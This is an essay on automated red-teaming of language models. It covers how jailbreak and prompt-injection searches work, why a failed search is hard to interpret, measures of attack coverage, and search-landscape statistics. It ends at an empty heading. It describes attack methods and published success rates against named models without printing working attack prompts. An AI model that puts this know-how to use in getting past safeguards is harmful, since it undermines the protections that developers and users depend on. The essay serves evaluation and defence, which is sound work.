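# What a Failed Search for Prompt Attacks Shows: Search Landscapes, Coverage and Red-Teaming Budgets

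## How automated prompt attacks search, and what a failed search can mean

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Red teamers who test a large language model try to make it produce output that its developer wants it to refuse or avoid. That output may be harmful text that a user asks for (a "jailbreak") or an action that a stranger requests through instructions hidden in an email or web page that the model reads ("prompt injection"). People first did this work by hand, and many still do. In automated red teaming, a program generates prompts, sends them to the model, scores the replies and uses the scores to decide what to try next. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this task as a search problem with a limited budget.

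When such a search succeeds, it shows that the attack exists, and others can try it themselves. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, and we need some terms to interpret it correctly.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed set of often tens of thousands. The target model is the model under test. An attack is a prompt that makes the target model misbehave in the sense above, and an attack method is a procedure that searches for attacks. A run is one execution of an attack method from one starting point. A campaign is the whole effort, including all its runs and methods. If it ends with no attack found, it has produced a null result.

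A judge also has to decide whether a reply counts as misbehaviour. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model with written instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns 1 or 0. They distinguish it from the true criterion of success, which testers can seldom check directly. Testers use the judge's verdicts to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which an attack method succeeds within a stated number of attempts. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 used this measure.

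For the same model and request, the measured success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For a request that works 1% of the time, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. They chose 392 because a published comparison had used a best-of-392 figure for one method and a single-attempt figure for another. A success rate of zero after one attempt per request is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker who keeps trying would find.

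### Three families of search

Researchers classify attack methods in several ways. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) separates feedback-driven optimisation, genetic search and refinement by a language model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses four groups, one of which is human red-teamers. For working out what a search has covered, the useful difference is how a method picks its next candidate. Some methods change tokens guided by a numerical score, some sample, and others have another model write the candidate.

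A token-changing method attaches a string of tokens to a request, then repeatedly replaces one token and keeps the replacement if a numerical score improves. The score usually stands in for the real goal. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) scored candidates by whether the reply would begin with a chosen harmful text, because generating and judging a whole reply for every candidate would take far more computation. They found that a reply that begins harmfully tends to continue that way. A tester who holds the model's weights can also compute a gradient, which estimates how each possible replacement would change the score. The estimate is rough because gradients describe very small changes, and one token can't be changed into another in small steps.

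Sampling doesn't steer the search. The tester draws many variants of a request, or many replies to the same request, and has the judge check each one. This is a surprisingly strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, and drew 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had compared 17 purpose-built methods on that model. The best reached 88% under a slightly different judge, while most of the others stayed below 60%. All of these figures probably overstate the danger, since some of the 160 requests were barely harmful. This is less of a problem for the comparison between sampling and the purpose-built methods.

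The last family uses another language model as the attacker. That model proposes a prompt in ordinary language, receives the target's reply, and tries again. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one such attacker, also called GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained by rewarding successful attacks while training a set of defender models to resist them. GPT-Red and human red-teamers attacked the model GPT-5.1 in the same set of prompt-injection scenarios, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans. But nobody can write down which prompts such an attacker is likely to propose. It may also use only a narrow range of strategies. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *AutoPI* that GPT-Red collapsed onto a small class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender.

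Many practical methods mix the families. For instance, Nasr and colleagues' search-based attack was a genetic algorithm in which a language model generated the mutations.

### From distracting sentences to automated attackers

The token-by-token approach predates chatbots. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answered questions about a paragraph. One of their programs added ten words of gibberish to the paragraph, choosing them one at a time from a random start and trying four more random starts if the first made no progress. It could use thousands of queries per example. Across four models, the average score for correct answers fell from 75.7% to 6.7%. The program needed the model's probabilities for its answers, because most word changes leave the answer itself unchanged and so give a local search little information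 about which changes help.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) built on an earlier method called HotFlip, using gradients to search for short strings that would mislead a model on any input from a dataset. In one test of logical inference, a trigger cut accuracy from about 90% to under 1%. They already reported an "attack success rate".

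Chat models proved harder to attack. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried two of the best available text attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. They did not conclude that Vicuna was robust, and conjectured that a better search would break such models. Later that year Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a short suffix to add to a harmful request and became the standard method of its kind. It found attacks on undefended and weakly defended models, though it was slow and took a fair amount of compute.

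In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tuned and scaled up familiar kinds of search to attack 12 published defences. They raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of the defences, though most had originally been published with rates near zero. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) write new attack methods, which outperform the 30 or more published ones they started from.

### The size of the space

Take the suffix search of 2023 and hold everything fixed except the suffix. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the number of possible suffixes is

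$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{90}.$$

Nasr and colleagues give the standard budget as 500 steps with 512 candidates at each step. That is 256,000 candidates, or about $2 \times 10^{-85}$ of the space, and slightly less if the search scores any string twice.

Faster hardware would not make it feasible to enumerate all long suffixes. A machine that had scored a billion billion suffixes every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{36}$ of them. The standard budget would cover every one-token suffix eight times over. Covering the two-token suffixes, of which there are about a billion, would take 4,000 times the standard budget, which is a lot of compute but possible. Covering every three-token suffix would take 128 million times the budget.

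The space is small in another sense, because any 20-token suffix can be turned into any other in at most 20 replacements. If attacks exist, at least one is therefore within 20 steps of the starting suffix, and the search has 500 steps. The difficulty is finding the right steps. Each suffix has 639,980 neighbours that differ from it in one token, and the 512 candidates considered at each step are less than 0.1% of those. The search uses the gradient to make that small selection a good one.

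A tester therefore has to draw conclusions about the whole space from a tiny part of it, and can do so in two ways. First, if similar suffixes tend to get similar scores, each score gives some information about suffixes that nobody tried. Second, a random sample can be used to estimate what share of suffixes are attacks. The precision of that estimate hardly depends on the size of the space, just as an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. But even a tiny share of such a large space is an enormous number of attacks. If one suffix in a million were an attack, there would be about $10^{84}$ attacks.

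### Four explanations of a null result

Faced with their own failed attacks, Carlini and colleagues saw two possible explanations: the models were truly robust, or the attacks were too weak to tell. "Too weak" covers several different faults, though, and they call for different remedies. It helps to split the possibilities into four:

1. No attack exists in the space searched.
2. Attacks exist there, but they are too rare for the budget.
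3. Attacks exist there and the budget was large enough to find one, but the search got trapped or misled.
4. The campaign found an attack and the judge missed it, or the attacks lie outside the space.

More than one can hold in the same campaign.

A search can prove that no attack exists only by trying every candidate, which is feasible for a suffix of one or two tokens but hopeless at twenty. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also give reason to distrust near-zero results. However, they chose those defences to cover a range of techniques, and many of the original evaluations had used fixed lists of old attacks or generic searches on small budgets. Their result shows that weak tests often give false reassurance, but not how likely it is that a null result from a strong campaign is wrong.

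A random search can fail simply because attacks are rare. Suppose again that one suffix in a million is an attack, and that a tester draws 256,000 suffixes at random. The chance of finding an attack is about 23%, so roughly three such campaigns in four would find nothing. Real rates can be low enough for this to matter. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 100 attempts would all fail 95% of the time, and 1,000 attempts would all fail 61% of the time. In practice, successful attacks may cluster in a few scenarios, which would make some campaigns almost certain to succeed and others almost certain to fail. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might have a different success rate.

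A trapped search is a different problem, because a larger budget may not fix it. A method that accepts only improvements can stop at a local optimum, a candidate that no neighbour beats even though better ones exist elsewhere. The score may also be a poor measure of the real goal and lead the search away from attacks. In either case, the search can miss attacks that exist. Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which brute force had already found a solution, and the better of the two attack methods they tested failed on nearly 90% of them.

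Something similar seems to happen with attackers that write in ordinary language. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but an attacker restricted to a single technique in only 36%. In at least 24% of the scenarios, the narrow search succeeded where the broad one had failed. They take this to suggest that a general search does not exhaust any one technique. Either the broad attacker could have used the technique but rarely did, in which case its search was misled, or it would never have produced it, in which case those attacks were in effect outside its search space. We can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

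A search can also appear to fail because the automated judge misses successful attacks. Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models had produced under the 2023 suffix search. A human annotator counted 48 of the replies as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 3 of the 48. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, missed 21, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35, largely because it has no category for misinformation. At the moderation tool's miss rate, a campaign that produced exactly one successful attack would record a null result about 73% of the time. One person labeled the replies, so the counts depend partly on that person's idea of harm, but that alone doesn't explain the gap between 3 misses and 35.

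Judges err in the other direction as well. If $\alpha$ is the true rate of success in a single attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. A judge prone to false alarms can thus report attacks on a model that never failed. A strict judge that never raises a false alarm shrinks the true rate by the factor TPR, and when the true rate is low to begin with, the measured one can easily come out as zero. Testers can at least repair this kind of error afterwards if they keep every reply and have a better judge read them again.

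A failed search leaves no such trace of attacks outside the space it covers. After their text attacks had mostly failed on Vicuna, Carlini and colleagues turned to systems that accept images as well as text, including Mini GPT-4, which uses Vicuna as its language model. By adjusting the pixels of an image, they made every system they tested produce the targeted toxic output in every case. A search over text could not have found those inputs, however large its budget.

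## Deciding what the search is supposed to cover

Coverage is the part of a stated space of attacks that a campaign could have detected. Testers have to state the space because they use "coverage" for at least four things: the strings they tried, the attack techniques they tried, the cells they filled in a grid of prompt types, and the share of real use or real attack traffic their tests represent. A campaign can score high on one of these and close to zero on another, and a null result means something different for each.

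### Strings

String coverage is the fraction of strings in the search space that a campaign tried. It is effectively zero for all but the shortest prompts, as the arithmetic for the suffix search showed.

Finding no attack after trying every string in a small space doesn't quite prove that none exists if the model picks its words partly at random, because a suffix that works one time in fifty will usually fail on a single try. A null result from a random sample of a large space puts an upper limit on the share of strings that are attacks, but few people need to know that share, since real attackers don't write random strings. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, point out that a uniform search spends nearly all its budget on unproductive text, while a search that makes small edits to known attacks stays close to them.

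### Attack techniques

Damianakis and Psounis propose counting ways of building an attack instead. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the model. Each of its six classes covers attacks that manipulate a different aspect of the text: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily defences can read it, the reason it gives to comply, the situation it describes, or the form of reply it asks for. The version they used in *AutoPI* divides these classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

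*AutoPI* (November 2026) also contains the clearest argument for caring about this kind of coverage. Let $R_c(f)$ be the survival of target model $f$, for instance the share of scenarios in which it holds out, against a best-effort attacker who may use only class $c$. One working technique is enough to break a model, so Damianakis and Psounis take robustness to be the minimum over all classes. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the full set of classes and a campaign tests only the subset $S$, then

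$$\min_{c \in S} R_c(f) \;\ge\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R_c(f).$$

A campaign that leaves out the weakest class therefore overstates robustness, unless it happens to include another class that is just as weak.

The inequality must hold because adding classes can never raise a minimum. How much it matters in practice depends on how uneven the classes are. In the Gemini 3.8 Flash results, an attacker confined to one technique did better than a general one, which suggests that the difference can be large. Omitting classes is also common. The benchmarks researchers usually use to test defences for AI agents cover only two to four of the six.

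Even the minimum over all six classes can be too optimistic. Suppose one class breaks half the scenarios and another class breaks the other half. The model resists each class in 50% of scenarios, so the minimum is 50%, but an attacker who tries both classes breaks every scenario. Attackers also combine classes. The median hand-curated injection template in PIAtlas's data uses two classes and three techniques, whereas AutoPI's experiments used one sub-technique at a time. Damianakis and Psounis present the minimum as an illustration and measure something simpler.

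That simpler measure is technique coverage, the fraction of classes, techniques or sub-techniques with at least one successful injection. A language model labels each successful text in three independent calls, with the attacker's identity hidden. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, AutoPI's broadest strategy succeeded against the open model Qwen3.6-35B with 31 of the 34 techniques. Climbing the Hill, a rival attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios but used only 21 techniques, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority, which shows that a high success rate can come from a narrow search.

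This measure can't describe a null result. An attacker with no successes has a technique coverage of zero whether it tried all 132 sub-techniques or just one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* defines coverage as the share of six threat categories with at least one detected failure, so its measure has the same problem. To interpret a failed search, we need to know which techniques the attacker tried, how often, and how well.

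AutoPI's run against Claude Haiku 5.5 shows what such a record would look like. Its broadest strategy allows 529 attempts per scenario: one fixed starting injection, then up to four short texts for each sub-technique. This strategy broke 6 of 97 scenarios. In the other 91, the null result means that a broad but shallow search failed, with about four attempts at each sub-technique, all written by one mid-sized open model.

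Shallow attempts can miss techniques that work. AutoPI's broadest strategy never succeeded with three techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, but at least one of the three rival attackers succeeded with each of them. Together, the four attackers succeeded with all 34 techniques. AutoPI stopped at its first success in each scenario, so it may not have tried those three in the scenarios where they would have worked. A count of techniques also leaves out any that nobody has catalogued. Damianakis and Psounis treat the completeness of their six classes as a hypothesis that a new exploit could refute.

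### Cells of a grid

Quality-diversity search makes coverage part of the search by looking for good candidates of many kinds, rather than for the single best candidate as an ordinary search does. It sorts candidates into cells by their characteristics and keeps the best one found in each cell, even if that one scores worse than candidates in other cells. It then makes new candidates by altering the ones it has kept. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites.

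*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) uses a grid with harm category on one axis and attack style, such as role play, on the other. At each step the program picks a stored prompt and a target cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The program drops rewrites that are too similar to each other, sends the rest to the model under attack, and has a judge score the replies. It keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, whereas an earlier system, Rainbow Teaming, kept one per cell. Against one small model, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

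That is a hundred times as many prompts, but most of the extra ones fall in the same cells. When Dang and colleagues compared the variety of wording using one prompt per cell, the two systems were about equal. RainbowPlus also files each prompt under the cell the rewriting model was told to target. If the model wrote a different kind of attack instead, the grid shows that cell as filled even though the campaign never tried the attack it stands for.

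In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites to map where models fail. Their grid has 25 × 25 = 625 cells. One axis is how indirectly the prompt makes its request, and the other is how much authority the prompt's writer claims. A language model places each prompt on both axes. Two other models score the reply from 0 to 1 for each of ten kinds of harm, and the highest of these becomes the prompt's harm score. The search started from 100 seed prompts and ran for 15,000 steps on each of three models.

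| Target model | Cells filled | Cells with harm score above 0.5 | Highest score | Mean score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Munshi and colleagues call connected regions of high harm (above 0.5) "behavioral attraction basins". In search theory, a basin is the set of starting points from which a given local search ends at the same local optimum. The study did not identify basins in that sense, which would have required starting local searches at many points and recording where each one ended.

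Each cell in these maps shows only the highest harm score found there, so one successful prompt puts a cell above the threshold however many others in it failed. The score also doesn't record which of the ten harms produced it, so high scores in neighbouring cells may come from unrelated harms. We can't tell from the maps whether a search that starts in a harmful region would end at an attack, or how rugged the landscape is.

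The GPT-5-Mini row is a null result. Three other methods with the same budget, including random sampling, also found nothing above 0.50 on that model. The search tried an average of at most about 33 prompts per filled cell, and it gives no information about the 173 cells it left empty.

Four very different methods all peaked at exactly 0.50, which is odd. The study appears to give equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their stated probabilities. Judges that voted "safe" may have reported high confidence in that verdict. A plain refusal would then score just under 0.5, which would explain both the ceiling and the mean of 0.47. If this guess is right, GPT-5-Mini mostly refused, and the search failed more clearly than the harm scores suggest.

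The share of cells filled depends on how the grid is drawn. If Munshi and colleagues had merged their cells into larger blocks, the same prompts would have filled at least as large a share, and probably a larger one. The choice of axes matters even more. A campaign could fill all 625 cells with English prompts and never try switching languages. Switching languages is one of six techniques that worked against Qwen3.6-35B for AutoPI's broadest strategy but for none of the strategies it was compared with.

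Filling more cells doesn't always mean finding more attacks, either. On GPT-OSS-20B, a method called PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly refines a prompt, filled 63% of the cells but found only 73 with scores above 0.5. MAP-Elites filled 36% and found 146. These comparisons deserve some caution because the same table contains an impossible entry, which lists 173 harmful cells but only 45 filled ones for the gradient-based suffix search on Llama-3-8B. The filled share also varies by chance. In three smaller runs on Mistral Large 3, it averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

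### Real use and real attacks

Testers can also weight each prompt by how often people send it. Software testers call the mix of inputs that a program receives in use its operational distribution. Suppose a tester draws $n$ conversations at random from the logs of a deployed model and finds no failures. Laplace's rule of succession, a classical estimate that Böhme (2018) recounts in *STADS*, gives a chance of $1/(n+2)$ that the next conversation fails. For 10,000 conversations, that is about 1 in 10,000.

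This may be just what a developer wants to know about ordinary users, but it shows very little about attackers. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 prompt injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. An agent that read 10,000 of those pages at random would have about a 10% chance of meeting even one injection, so a null result would mostly reflect how rare attacks are.

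Sampling from attack traffic would fix this, if testers could get the data. Public competitions are the nearest substitute. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets, some of them from competitions, into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. In two of the competitions, only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded. Competitors who faced a live defence used fake formatting, obfuscation and social pressure far more often than curated datasets do, so benchmark prompts can be a poor guide to what attackers send. The collection can't be used to weight attacks by how often they are sent, because Damianakis and Psounis removed exact duplicates. Attackers also change their methods when a defence changes, so a null result on last year's attack traffic is good evidence only about attackers who still use the same methods.

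### Estimating what is still unseen

To say what share of all techniques a campaign has covered, a tester needs a complete list of techniques. The Good-Turing estimate avoids this. Alan Turing devised it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next find will be of a kind not seen before:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

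where $n$ is the number of finds so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a campaign has produced 1,000 successful attacks, and 12 kinds of attack appear only once among them, the chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 1.2%.

This works because any one of the 1,000 finds could equally have come last. The last find would have been new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 12 of the 1,000. If kind $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$ on each draw, the expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is the expected probability of a new kind after $n-1$ draws. This requires the draws to be independent and the $p_i$ to stay fixed, but it doesn't require any assumption about how many kinds there are.

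The estimate can be quite imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that, for any set of probabilities, the error is no more than $1/n + 2.42\sqrt{\ln(4/\gamma)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$. For 1,000 finds and 95% confidence, this limit is about 16 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as 17% when the estimate is 1.2%. Typical errors are much smaller. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below $1/n$, so the typical error for 1,000 finds is at most about 3 points.

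A campaign with a null result has no finds to count. Böhme solved this problem for fuzzing by counting the kinds of input tried instead. Fuzzing is a kind of software testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and watches for crashes. Böhme compared it to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, in which each input is an individual animal and its species is the path it takes through the code. A fuzzer that has found no crashes may still have seen thousands of species. If crashing and non-crashing inputs count as different species, any input that crashes the program must belong to a species this fuzzer hasn't seen yet. The probability that the next input belongs to a new species is therefore an upper bound on the residual risk, Böhme's term for the probability that the next input crashes the program.

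In Böhme's example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a widely used image library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance was below one in a million. A related formula, which also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice, estimates how many paths the fuzzer can reach in total. At 24 hours that estimate was about 5,200, of which the fuzzer had found 98%. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the estimate was too low by at least 190.

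Böhme's bound applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. It also relies on Böhme's explicit hypothesis that the rare species already found carry almost all the information about those still missing. This is plausible for thousands of program paths, many of them rare, but much less so for a short list of attack techniques. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 random prompts, spread evenly over 34 techniques, and none succeeds. No technique has appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. Yet if one in 1,000 prompts from that source were a successful attack, all 1,000 prompts would still fail 37% of the time. Applying the method to language models would require sorting prompts or replies into much finer categories.

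### When the search adapts

The more serious difficulty is that most strong attack methods learn as they go, so the probabilities $p_i$ change during the search. Many fuzzers adapt too. When an input reaches a new path, the fuzzer saves it and tries variations on it, which makes neighbouring paths more likely to turn up next. In 2018 Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries became rarer, and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate on six programs. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in adaptive campaigns, and that an engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

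Correcting for adaptation has proved hard. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One underestimated the risk by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other two overestimated it, by factors of roughly 30 and 70 on average. A tester relying on the first would stop while the risk was still large, while a tester relying on either of the others would waste time on unnecessary testing.

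Automated red teaming probably has the same problem, perhaps worse. An attacker rewarded for success tends to repeat whatever worked, as Climbing the Hill did with authority claims. As the repeats accumulate, $n$ grows but few new kinds appear, so the estimate falls even though the search is still missing as many attacks as before. In the example of 1,000 finds, 1.2% would then be at best the chance that this attacker produces something new if it keeps searching the same way, and a different attacker might produce something new on its first try.

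One way to restore the assumption is to treat each run as a single draw. Runs with the same settings and independent random starts are independent of each other, however much the search adapts within each one. A run may produce several kinds of attack, so we can use an idea from Lee and Böhme and divide the number of runs that produced at least one kind seen in no other run by the total number of runs. This makes the sample much smaller. If the 1,000 finds came from 20 runs, then $n$ is 20. Even in the simpler case of one find per run, the 95% guarantee above would then be useless, because it would allow an error of more than 100 percentage points.

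## Measuring the shape of the search landscape

We can learn more from a search about the prompts it didn't try when similar prompts get similar scores. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced a way to picture this in 1932. He imagined genotypes as places on a map and their fitness as height, so that evolution becomes a walk uphill. Computer scientists use the same picture for search problems and call it a fitness landscape or search landscape.

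### Candidates, neighbours and scores

*Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (Verel, Collard and Clergue, 2007) defines a landscape as a set of candidates, a rule that lists each candidate's neighbours, and a function that scores each candidate. In a search, a candidate's neighbours are those the search can reach from it in one step.

Changing the rule for what counts as a step changes the landscape, even if the model and every score stay the same. Take the prompt "Summarise this letter". If a step swaps one token, its neighbours include "Summarise this banana" and many other useless sentences, while "Tell me briefly what she wrote" is several steps away. If a step paraphrases the whole sentence, "Tell me briefly what she wrote" is a neighbour and "Summarise this banana" isn't. A prompt that no neighbour beats under one rule may have a better neighbour under the other.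 *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) uses "sharpness" to mean that a slight rewording can make a good prompt fail. This describes the paraphrase landscape and is little evidence about token swaps.

When a language model writes the next candidate, the current candidate's neighbours are whatever the model tends to write under its instructions. *ReEvo* (2024), a paper on language models that write optimisation programs, compares the landscapes with and without a step in which the model reflects on earlier results. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps similar searches on six tasks and finds many separate peaks. A red team that rewrites its attacker's instructions therefore changes the landscape even if the target stays the same, so ruggedness depends on the target, the score and the attack method together.

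### Random walks and correlation length

Ruggedness is how quickly scores become unrelated as one moves away from a candidate. To measure it, a tester starts at a random candidate, moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, and keeps going whether the score rises or falls. This gives a list of scores $f_1, \dots, f_k$ with mean $\bar f$. The autocorrelation at $s$ steps compares each score with the one $s$ steps later. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) has the formula for a sample:

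$$r(s) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k-s}(f_i-\bar f)(f_{i+s}-\bar f)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-\bar f)^2}.$$

A value near 1 means that candidates $s$ steps apart score much alike, and a value near 0 means that one score is no guide to the other. Write $\rho(s)$ for the true value that $r(s)$ estimates. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step, one number describes the whole curve:

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln \rho(1)}.$$

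This is the correlation length, the number of steps after which the correlation has fallen to $1/e$, or about 37%.

The formula assumes exponential decay. *Set-based Multiobjective Fitness Landscapes* (2012) points out that a walk represents the whole landscape only if the landscape is statistically isotropic, meaning that it looks much the same wherever the walk starts. Prompt landscapes probably don't meet this condition. A walk that swaps random tokens soon reaches gibberish and stays there, so the tester measures that region instead of the whole landscape.

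Noise can also mislead testers, because a model's replies vary from one try to the next. Independent noise adds to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance, so it multiplies every correlation by the share of variance that isn't noise. If half the variance is noise, a true $\rho(1)$ of 0.9 shows up as 0.45, and the apparent correlation length drops from 9.5 steps to about 1.3, which makes a smooth landscape look very rugged. Testers can correct for this by scoring some candidates several times and measuring how much each one's scores vary.

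### A landscape with a ruggedness dial

Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin's NK model lets us see what such readings mean in a case where we know the answer. Each candidate is a string of $N$ positions, each holding one of $q$ letters. Each position contributes a random number that depends on its own letter and the letters at $K$ other positions, and the score is the average of the $N$ contributions.

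With $K=0$, each position has a best letter regardless of the others, so there is a single peak and any uphill search finds it. With $K=N-1$, changing one letter redraws every contribution, and neighbouring scores are unrelated. In between, a one-letter change redraws the contribution of that position and, on average, of $K$ others. The remaining $N-K-1$ contributions stay as they were, so

$$\rho(1) = \frac{N-K-1}{N}.$$

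This is the one-step case of a general formula for any distance in *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* (Jain and Krug, 2006). With $N=20$ and $K=1$, $\rho(1)$ is 0.9 and the correlation length is about 9.5 steps. The correlation length falls to 2.8 steps with $K=5$ and about 1.3 with $K=10$. Even at $K=0$ it is only 19.5 steps, so a correlation length of 10 or 15 steps means a smooth landscape for a 20-token suffix.

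The fully random case also tells us how many local optima to expect. Each string has $N(q-1)$ neighbours that differ from it in one position. If all scores are independent, each member of the group formed by a string and its neighbours is equally likely to be the best. The string is therefore a local optimum with probability $1/(N(q-1)+1)$, and the expected number of local optima is

$$\frac{q^N}{N(q-1)+1}.$$

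For 20 binary positions, this number of local optima is about 50,000, or one string in 21. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it is about $2\times10^{84}$, but only one string in 640,000. Both the number and the share of local optima are hard to interpret without knowing how many neighbours each candidate has.

Huang, Mao and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems*, counted local optima directly by measuring every combination of 15 to 20 settings for a compiler, a web server and a database under 32 workloads. This took six months and over 86 million measurements. On average, between 2.6% and 4.2% of configurations were local optima, close to the 4.4% they cite for a maximally rugged NK landscape with 20 positions. For a 20-token suffix, a tester would have to score all 639,980 neighbours just to confirm that a stalled search has reached a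 local optimum. If 512 neighbours drawn at random all score worse, up to about 3,700 others could still score better (at 95% confidence).

### Direction, flat ground and the map of peaks

Autocorrelation shows whether scores can guide a search, but not whether they lead towards the solution. Testers check this with the fitness-distance correlation. They take a sample of candidates, measure how far each one is from the best solution (or the nearest, if there are several), and correlate that distance with the score. If scores rise towards the solution, the correlation is strongly negative. If it is near zero, the scores don't show which direction to search. *Hybrid Beamforming for RIS-Aided Communications* (2021) classes a problem as misleading when the correlation is 0.15 or more, meaning that higher-scoring candidates tend to be farther from the solution.

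The sign is easy to get wrong because it flips when the goal is to minimise the score. In *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, Huang, Zhou and Li (2025) say that strongly negative values indicate easy landscapes, but their summary table lists higher values as easier. GraphFLA is their software for computing 20 such measures.

A red team that found no attack has no solution to measure distances from. It can instead measure from an attack that works on a less protected version of the model, or from attacks the search found for other requests. In both cases, the landscape may differ from the one where the search failed.

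A search can also reach a flat region, a connected set of equal-scoring candidates that Verel and colleagues call a neutral network. The search gets no feedback while crossing one, but the crossing can still lead to better candidates. Jain and Krug recount a word game that the biologist John Maynard Smith used to show this, in which WORD becomes WORE, GORE, GONE and finally GENE. Each step changes one letter and makes a real word, so a player can get from WORD to GENE without using a non-word. A simple measure of flatness is the longest run of unchanged scores in a random walk, divided by the walk's length.

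In attack searches, the flatness of the landscape depends largely on which score the tester chooses. If the score is the judge's verdict of 0 or 1 and the walk finds no attack, every score is 0 and the autocorrelation formula divides zero by zero. The tester needs a graded score, such as the probability that the reply begins in a certain way.

A local optima network maps the peaks of a landscape, with each local optimum as a node. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) weights the link from one optimum to another by the probability that a single move out of the first optimum's basin lands in the second's. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues, 2008) extracted complete networks from small NK landscapes and found "small worlds", in which a few links lead from almost any optimum to any other. When a space is too large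 to map completely, a tester can run a local search until it stops, change a few tokens in the result, search again from there and record where it stops.

In many combinatorial problems, the good peaks cluster in what *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (2011) describes as a "central massif", so finding one good peak suggests that better ones are nearby. Huang, Mao and Li did not find this clustering in their software landscapes. The local optima were spread about as evenly as randomly chosen configurations, and most were far from the global optimum.

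### What researchers have measured on prompts

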